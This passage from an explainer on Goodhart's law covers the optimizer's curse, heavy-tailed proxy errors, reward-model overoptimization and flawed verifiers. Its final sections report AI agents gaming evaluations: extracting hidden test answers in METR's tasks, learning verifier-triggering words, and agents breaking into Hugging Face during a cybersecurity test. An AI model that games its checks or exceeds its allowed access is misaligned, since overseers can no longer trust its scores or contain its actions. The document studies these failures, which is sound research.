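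They also consider errors that don't involve weights. In one of their models, researchers deploy an agent if its values differ from human values in no more than a given share of possible states. In the example, the agent controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with them about the first three but values the crash at 1. As it gets better at reaching the states it values, it becomes certain to cause the crash.

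Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, an error about a single state is enough to cause such a catastrophe. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so an agent that prefers the crash could pass even a test that tolerates disagreement on only one setting in a million. If people consider some states perfect, the catastrophe also requires the agent to undervalue all of them, because no state can score above 1.

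The theorem shows that a catastrophic agent could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. It also allows for errors that a wrong weight can't cause. When the official raises the weight on schools, he raises the score of every budget that spends more on schools. Similar budgets keep similar scores, so he can't move one disastrous budget to the top without changing the scores of those similar to it. A learned score may contain such isolated errors, and each additional option is another place where one could occur.

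## How the number of options searched magnifies error

Suppose a proxy is right on average but scores each option a little too high or too low by chance:

proxy utility = true utility + error

Choosing the highest-scoring option selects for both terms on the right. If the tenant views ten equally good flats and her impression of each is a few points off, she will take the one she overrated most. It will probably disappoint her, even though she did not overrate the flats on average.

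### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their result requires only that the estimates be unbiased, meaning that each option's error averages zero. Call the chosen option C and the truly best option B. C's score is at least as high as B's, and its true utility is no higher, so the proxy overrates C by at least as much as it overrates B. Since B's error averages zero, C's average error can't be negative, and it is positive whenever there is some chance of choosing the wrong option.

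The size of the disappointment depends on the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces examples from Smith and Winkler in which every option has the same true value and the errors follow a bell curve. With two options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error. The average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

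Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007), which fixed an error in their original simulation that had made the curse look much weaker.

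Disappointment also shrinks when the options share errors. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil there is, a wrong guess raises or lowers all the scores together and favours none. Wrong weights cause shared errors too, so the letting agent doesn't get an independent chance of overrating a flat with each similar one viewed.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, estimated how much the curse matters in practice. They studied 5,610 decisions about transport projects between 2000 and 2014, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. Costs overran by a total of $2.77 billion. They attributed only about 24% of the overrun to the optimism planners are often accused of, which makes estimates too low across the board, and the rest to selection. This split depends on a statistical model of the rejected alternatives,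 because nobody knows what they would have cost.

In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. If the tenant's ten impressions are equally reliable, her best choice is still the flat she liked most.

That changes when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, five actions are each worth $10 and five are each worth −$20. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. A bad action has the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so choosing the action with the highest estimate yields about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for choosing at random.

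### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the chooser believed before the analysis. Suppose that true utilities are spread around an average μ with standard deviation s, and that an estimate's error has standard deviation σ. If both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

μ + (estimate − μ) × s²/(s² + σ²)

The correction moves an estimate with a large error most of the way back to the average. For example, let μ be 0 and s be 1. An option with an estimate of 3 and an error of σ = 2 has a corrected value of 0.6, while one with an estimate of 2 and an error of σ = 0.5 has a corrected value of 1.6, so the correction reverses the choice. If the errors were equally large, the correction would shrink both estimates by the same proportion and leave their ranking unchanged.

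*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives short proofs that choosing by corrected estimates removes the average disappointment and never lowers the average true utility. Both results require the chooser to have correct beliefs about μ, s and σ, and Ben-Haim asks where those beliefs would come from. Some of the disappointment returns if, for instance, the chooser overestimates how much the options vary. Someone with two independent estimates of every option can avoid this problem by using one set to choose and the other to forecast. The forecast is then unbiased, but the choice uses only part of the information.

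### A longer search with bell-curve errors

Smith and Winkler's simplest examples give every option the same true value, so searching more options increases disappointment without improving the choice. Suppose instead that true utility and error vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores, which are the sum of the two, then have a standard deviation of √2. If the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve is m on average, the highest of N scores averages √2 × m. True utility and error are equally spread, so each contributes half of that average, or m/√2.

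| Options | Score of the option chosen | Its true utility | True utility of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

In every row, the chosen option's proxy value is twice its true utility. As the search grows from ten options to a million, the disappointment rises from 1.09 to 3.44, and the loss against the best available option rises from 0.45 to 1.42. But the chosen option's true utility also more than triples, so stopping at ten options to limit these errors would leave the chooser worse off.

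The chosen option has 71% of the best option's true utility however many options are searched, because the correlation between score and true utility is 0.71. This is the cosine rule again, with an angle of 45 degrees.

Smith and Winkler's correction halves every score here, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change which option ranks first. If the chooser wrongly believes that true utilities have a standard deviation of 3, she multiplies the scores by 0.9. With a million options, she expects a utility of 6.2 and gets 3.4.

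### A longer search with heavy-tailed errors

The encouraging result depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. For example, the curve

2 / [π(1 + x²)²]

is a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. It has the same mean and standard deviation as the bell curve in the last example, but about one error in 4,800 is above 10. On the bell curve, fewer than one in 10²² are. The next table keeps the true utilities as they were and compares the two kinds of error.

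| Options | Bell-curve error: score | Bell-curve error: true utility | Heavy-tailed error: score | Heavy-tailed error: true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

With ten options, the two proxies give results too similar to tell apart. With a million, the option chosen using the heavy-tailed proxy scores 81 but has almost no true utility. When the error follows a bell curve, a very high score most likely comes from true utility and error both being high. When the error is heavy-tailed, such a score is much more likely to come from one enormous error, and an option with an enormous error probably has ordinary true utility.

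Searching less would help in this example, since the chooser does better with 100 options than with a million. Proposals such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the higher-scoring options, deliberately limit selection. Knowing the distribution of errors would help more. Options that score 3 have an average true utility of about 1.5, those that score 10 average 0.4, and those that score 100 average 0.04. A chooser who knew this would take an option that scores about 3 instead of the one that scores 81.

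True utility does not fall below zero, the average for an option picked at random, in either column. If the error is independent of true utility, better options are always at least somewhat more likely to get high scores, so selecting for high scores may not help but does no harm on average. Selection was harmful in Arbital's example because the bad actions had the larger errors. The assumption of independence also fails for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent, which raises its proxy by taking resources from things people care about.

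### A penalty for straying from a base policy

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined whether a common safeguard solves the problem of heavy tails. When developers train a language model on scores from a reward model, they usually start from a base policy, which is the model before this training, and penalize the new policy for giving answers with different probabilities. The quantity to maximize is

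average reward − β × divergence from the base policy

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also gave the loss in the town's budget. Developers hope that a policy close to the base policy will stay where the reward model is reliable.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They construct such a policy by making very high rewards slightly more common. For example, with the heavy-tailed scores from the table, a new policy could give answers scoring above 1,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 1.5, with a divergence of only 0.014. If it instead gave answers scoring above a million one time in a million, the average would rise by the same amount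 with a divergence of about 0.00003. When scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, raising the average by 1.5 requires a divergence of at least 0.56.

These policies gain almost no true utility. Nearly all of their answers are the same as before, and the few new ones score highly because of error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", by which they mean that utility ends up no better than under the base policy, not that it becomes terrible.

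They also study a chooser who picks at random among all options that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of true utility and has heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of true utility, the average true utility of the chosen option returns to that of a random option. If the error is independent and has very light tails, such as those of a bell curve, and true utility has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

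The result about the penalty shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence grow as training continues, which could still raise true utility. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do, because the policy can then raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme. Capping the reward prevents this problem but can cause another if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

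Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

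They also searched for strings that would get unusually high rewards from Starling. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, which is very little for a divergence of 13.35. But they couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and tests of two models reveal little about larger reward models or other sources of reward.

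Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result, because they may depend on true utility. Suppose a proxy scores options exactly, except for mediocre ones with true utility between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The errors then average zero at every level of true utility. But nearly every option that scores above a high enough threshold is a mediocre one with a large error, so as the threshold rises, the average true utility of the options above it approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give the limit as zero, but the mediocre options with the highest scores tend to be those with true utility near 1. They suspect that some dependence between error and true utility explains why experiments with language models have found true quality falling under heavy optimization,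 even though the reward models they tested seem light-tailed.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy weakens its connection with the goal. The causal form involves interventions that change the system, and the adversarial form involves other agents with their own goals. The other two forms can arise from selection alone.

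In the regressional form, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy is the goal plus a bell-curve error, as in the first table above. They consider this form unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. It need not be serious, though, since more search still increased true utility in that table.

The extremal form occurs when the situations with the highest proxy scores differ from the ordinary ones in which people observed the connection between proxy and goal. Sometimes the observed rule was an approximation that held only within a limited range, and sometimes a different rule applies beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict wind damage as they do at lower speeds.

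The heavy-tailed example combines the two forms. It is regressional because the proxy is always true utility plus an independent error. It is also extremal for anyone who fitted a straight line only to options scoring below 3. They would conclude that higher scores mean better options, and that rule fails at higher scores even though nothing about the errors has changed.

### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's Curse. According to Arbital, a powerful agent that optimizes a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy exceeds true utility. This requires no ill will, because the agent searches for high scores and some scores are high only because the proxy overestimates utility.

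Smith and Winkler's decision-maker has the right goal but uncertain estimates of how well each option would achieve it. Yudkowsky applies the argument to errors in the goal itself, which don't go away as the agent learns more about the world. Suppose designers make the mistake of defining an AI system's target as whatever human brains value in some technical sense. While the system knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence about the target. After studying brains thoroughly, it correctly concludes that the target, as defined, is to give people heroin, and it stops treating their objections as evidence.

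Arbital also extends the argument to Smith and Winkler's correction. The corrected estimates depend on beliefs about how options vary and how large the errors are, and a search over enough options will find places where those beliefs are wrong. In the heavy-tailed example, a chooser who wrongly assumed that the errors followed a bell curve would halve every score and still pick the option that scores 81. An agent can also search a vast number of possible plans without comparing them one by one, by repeatedly adjusting a plan in whatever direction raises its score.

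The argument shows that a wider search finds larger errors, but not that true utility falls. According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and Scott Garrabrant pointed out that when proxy and true utility are positively correlated and follow a joint bell curve, choosing the option with the highest proxy score is still the best strategy and probably yields a great deal of true utility. Kwa and colleagues' theorems supply some of the missing conditions.

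### Optimized portfolios

Investors met the same problem when they began choosing portfolios by formula. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method picks the mix of assets with the best balance of expected return and risk, but needs estimates of both. In 1989 Richard Michaud argued that such optimizers tend to maximize the errors in their estimates. The optimizers put the most money into assets that did well by chance.

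Suppose an investor has two funds with the same expected return. Each has an annual standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. She maximizes the expected return minus 1.5 times the variance, which represents a moderate dislike of risk. If D is the difference in expected return that she estimates, she puts this share of her money into the first fund:

½ + D/0.024

Since the true difference is zero, she should split her money equally. But an estimate of D from ten years of returns has a typical error of 2.8 percentage points, and each percentage point moves 42% of her money from one fund to the other. A typical error therefore leads her to put 168% of her money into one fund and pay for the excess by selling borrowed shares of the other. After allowing for risk, she expects to do 1.7 percentage points a year better than with an equal split, but on average she does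 1.7 points worse.

Her loss follows the squared-error rule, but it is large because the funds are so similar that a small apparent advantage justifies an extreme position. She can split her money in infinitely many ways, but she makes only one independent error, so the number of options can't explain the size of her loss.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the mean-variance method and its refinements with putting an equal share into every asset. They tested 14 models on seven datasets, judging each portfolio by returns that had not been used to choose it. None of the models was consistently better than equal shares in return relative to risk, in the guaranteed return that an investor would value as much as the portfolio, or in the amount of trading required.

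Optimizing more assets requires estimating more quantities. With 25 assets, the basic method needs 350 estimates (25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances). With 50 assets, it needs 1,325. In simulations based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues found that the mean-variance method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. The 6,000-month figure is the source of a popular claim, quoted in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, that investors would need 500 years of data before the formula became worthwhile.

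*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) later repeated the comparison. However, these studies don't show that investors should ignore all data. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation*, which evaluates portfolios from 1926 to 2012, argues for simpler models that use limited information, such as how much each asset's return fluctuates, without estimating how every pair of assets moves together.

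## What experiments with trained systems show

To measure a loss, researchers need to know the true utility of what a system produces. For a chatbot's answers, the closest measure of that utility is people's judgement, but collecting enough judgements at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people.

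### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues' stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They treated its scores as true utility and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels, and used each as a proxy. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track both gold and proxy scores as they selected more strongly for high proxy scores.

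They applied search pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher proxy scores. For both, Gao and colleagues measured the divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n sampling this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

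best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves start at zero, the average for the base policy, rise to a peak, then fall. With best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the curve returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For example, if the gold score peaked at 100 answers, it would return to zero at about five million. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

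The curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows what a small proxy picked.

| Answers searched | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
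| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, and few people would agree with that ranking. Gao and colleagues' curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model. Any gap between the gold model and what people want is a further error that the curves don't measure.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

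The gold score would have kept rising if the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed. Because it fell, the errors must either have had heavier tails, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, or have depended on features of the answers. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that selecting hard for a high proxy score produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and that the proxy may leave out something important about them. They compare this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes.

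The experiment itself shows selection on error. Gao and colleagues did not remove any attribute from the proxies, which received the same answers as the gold model, and they did not measure which qualities of the answers had declined.

### How often true reward falls

True utility can also rise and then fall when the proxy omits nothing. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small simulated worlds, where they could calculate the true reward of any policy. Some were grids with up to 14 squares a side, including some with a cliff the agent could slip off. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random moves between them.

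The researchers made ten proxies for each true reward function by mixing in increasing amounts of another random reward function. They then increased the search pressure from random behaviour to full maximization of the proxy. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, it never dropped below an earlier peak, though it could still end up short of the best possible. These percentages depend on the mix of proxies, some of which were almost unrelated to the true reward.

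Their explanation is geometric. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum in which the attributes are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the weights are the rewards for doing so. The feasible combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, so a wrong reward function means wrong weights on a frontier made of flat pieces.

Suppose a robot can work up to ten hours a day and now spends two hours sweeping and two mowing. An hour of sweeping is worth 1 and an hour of mowing 1.2, but the proxy swaps these values. Training at first adds time to both jobs, because both raise the proxy. When the ten hours are full, the robot sweeps for 5.3 hours and mows for 4.7, and true utility has risen from 4.4 to 10.9. After that, the robot can sweep more only by mowing less. It ends up sweeping for all ten hours, which lowers true utility to 10. Mowing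 for all ten hours would have been worth 12.

The proxy's weights are only about 10 degrees from the true ones, but the robot loses 17% of the best utility because the frontier is straight. On a quarter-circle frontier, the same error would lose less than 2%.

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to decide when to stop training. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the proxy's weights and the true ones, and let φ be the angle between the proxy's weights and the direction in which training is moving the policy. Once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently cos φ drops below sin θ, some true reward within θ of the proxy could be falling. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. If θ is 10 degrees, the robot's threshold is about 18% of that rate. Swapping mowing for sweeping gains only 9% of it, so the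 rule stops training as soon as the ten hours are full, before true utility starts to fall.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. If sweeping were really worth 1.3 and mowing 1, the robot's proxy would be nearly right, and stopping when the hours were full would lose 11%. The rule also depends on a good estimate of θ, because if θ is set too low, true reward may fall as much as it would have without the rule.

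### Later studies of reward models

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and derived a limit on how much true utility selection can gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

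Here σ is the standard deviation of true utility among answers, K is the divergence from the base policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even someone who knew which of those was best could gain no more than the highest of 2pM draws from a bell curve, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM. The K in the formula also accounts for the early rise with √K that Gao and colleagues measured.

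In the experiments, the highest gold score reached grew roughly as √(ln M), even when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well, but either way the returns diminish quickly. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The formula concerns selection on error, since Aouad and colleagues assume that answers' true utilities are independent draws from a bell curve. It implies that gains stop at the limit set by the data, but it doesn't imply that true utility then falls.

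Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found such a levelling-off in reinforcement learning. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models against proxy reward models built on the same two families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score, but the gold score was at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

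These results fit with Gao and colleagues' curves. Wang and colleagues penalized divergence from the base policy, while Gao and colleagues used no such penalty in most of their runs. When they did, it worked much like stopping early. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their penalty, and in one exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067. Their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the plateau may not carry over to much larger ones.

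Experiments confirm that when a proxy is better, more of its gain is matched by a gain in true utility. When proxies were used to pick the best of 64 answers, the unmatched share of the gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. However, a proxy's average accuracy over all answers can mislead. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers, since strong selection picks from those.

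It is less clear how the size of the model being trained affects over-optimization. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion, but that result used methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, these methods deteriorate in much the same way at high divergence.

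The same survey reports that retraining the reward model on fresh judgements slows the decline, though each retraining helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight.

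### Attributes that the score leaves out

Some attributes changed more than Wang and colleagues' average gold score did. Neither of their proxies could check facts. The researchers asked each model some ordinary factual questions, and also asked about roughly 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, where the honest reply is that the model can't verify them.

| Language model | Proxy it was trained on | Correct | Left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
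|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, so both models made more things up. The Llama proxy gave higher scores for appearing diligent, such as by explaining how to look something up, so its models mostly stopped answering. The model in the last row answered only 2% of ordinary factual questions correctly, which makes it the closest example of an attribute falling to its minimum when the utility function omits it. The average gold score barely reflected this because its prompts rarely tested truthfulness in this way.

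Yet the Llama proxy also made both models less likely to invent things, although it couldn't detect whether a thing existed. An attribute that the proxy omits can still improve when it tends to occur with something the proxy rewards.

A bad behavior can also stay about as common as it was before training. Wang and colleagues tested how often a model adopts a wrong answer that the user has suggested. The gold score for such replies was much lower, but the proxies scored them about the same as other replies. Models therefore gained nothing by adopting the user's wrong answer more or less often, and how often they did so hardly changed during training. In Dantzig's menus, by contrast, adding salt raised the score.

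*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies a model that explains decisions by citing the features behind them. The model was trained with a flawed checker that tested whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Relevance declined because citing everything is an easy way to be sufficient, and one late explanation cited eight features where three would have been enough. Training on the true score for the same number of steps raised it to 0.871, so the optimization was harmful only in combination with the flawed checker.

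A proxy can also reward something worthless. Wang and colleagues found that, with a Qwen model and a Qwen proxy, formatting such as bullet points accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained for surface features such as citations and legal jargon raised its proxy score from −0.5 to 1.7, while its true score stayed near zero. The training didn't improve the model but didn't make it worse, just as a positive weight on something worthless in the town's budget wasted only the money spent on it.

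Developers increasingly score answers by having another AI model check them against each item in a rubric, a list of what a good answer should include. This makes the attributes explicit, but the judge can still be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with two judges on medical and scientific questions. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the other agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. With the better judge, the gap between the two scores was smaller but did not close. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that when the test tasks differ from the training tasks, a score like the panel's can rise and then fall, as in Gao and colleagues' results, instead of levelling off. Both results show that training selected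 for the judges' errors, but neither identifies an attribute that was driven to its minimum.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Many current systems learn to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers, such as sums or programs. A verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the model trains to have more accepted. Verifiers make mistakes, but some kinds do little lasting damage. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction g of correct ones, at random. A model that is correct with probability c then has an average score of

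f + (1 − f − g)c

As long as f and g add up to less than 1, the model can raise its score only by being correct more often. Random mistakes shrink the differences between policies' scores but don't change how the policies rank, so they are harmless in much the same way that a wrong weight can be. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise argues that what happens to true reward doesn't depend only on whether the proxy is imperfect.

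Mistakes that follow a pattern can do much more harm, because a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier with planted errors. The models answered about 20% of problems correctly at the start and about 90% after training with a perfect verifier.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on correctness |
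|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

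The last two errors, though similar, encouraged different behaviour. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still mostly reasoned correctly after it, while those that learned to write "python" produced code they couldn't run and made up its output. Once nearly every answer passes, correctness no longer affects the score, so it is in effect an omitted attribute. Correctness falls to its minimum only if the behaviour that gets answers accepted interferes with solving the problem.

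When the verifier rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Egashira and colleagues counted only correctness as true reward, so they recorded a delay. The loss would have been greater for someone who reads only English, because they couldn't have read the answers.

In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier's initial error rate did not predict how well the trained models performed. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models, probably because its one-sided errors pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. The arithmetic task made these error patterns easy to isolate, but a real verifier may make several kinds of error at once.

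Even random mistakes can do harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and found that such errors mostly slow learning, but lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for divergence. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that wrong rejections and wrong acceptances both do material damage. It cites an analysis of mathematical training data in which more than 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct.

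In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a tenth of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and acceptance and correctness both rose with more optimization for as long as the experiment ran. When half were wrong at the start, acceptance rose while correctness fell. The share of wrong answers can therefore matter for a given kind of error, even though it doesn't predict the outcome across the kinds that Egashira and colleagues planted.

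### Agents that find unintended ways to score

Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because the models weren't capable enough. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. Agents that can run programs and inspect files have far more ways to obtain a high score than a model that writes a single answer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an agent more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). It then estimates the length of task that the agent completes half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mainly on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

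| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range where it trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest may be an underestimate, because the agent might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating.

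In some cases the agent extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. Such attempts can pass the same tests as real solutions without solving the problem, so changing the weights on the test results wouldn't help. Favoring these attempts for their high scores is selection on error, and the errors are isolated, like the one about the train crash in Cross and colleagues' railway junction.

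METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result shows that capable agents can find high-scoring options that a test's designers did not intend, and enough of them to raise the estimated time horizon more than twentyfold. It doesn't establish that stronger optimization caused the cheating, because METR did not vary the amount of training and believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. Nor does it show an attribute at its lowest possible value.

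Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that METR investigated with Redwood Research. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. This suggests that the agents were looking for errors in the score, but it doesn't show that any attribute the score left out fell to its minimum.

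## Ways of limiting how hard an imperfect utility is maximized

A designer who can't write down the true utility can still change how an agent uses the proxy. The agent can select less strongly, avoid changing attributes the proxy omits, switch to a new proxy as circumstances change, or use several candidate utilities at once. Each method removes one of the conditions for a large loss, but each has a drawback.

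### Drawing at random from the better options

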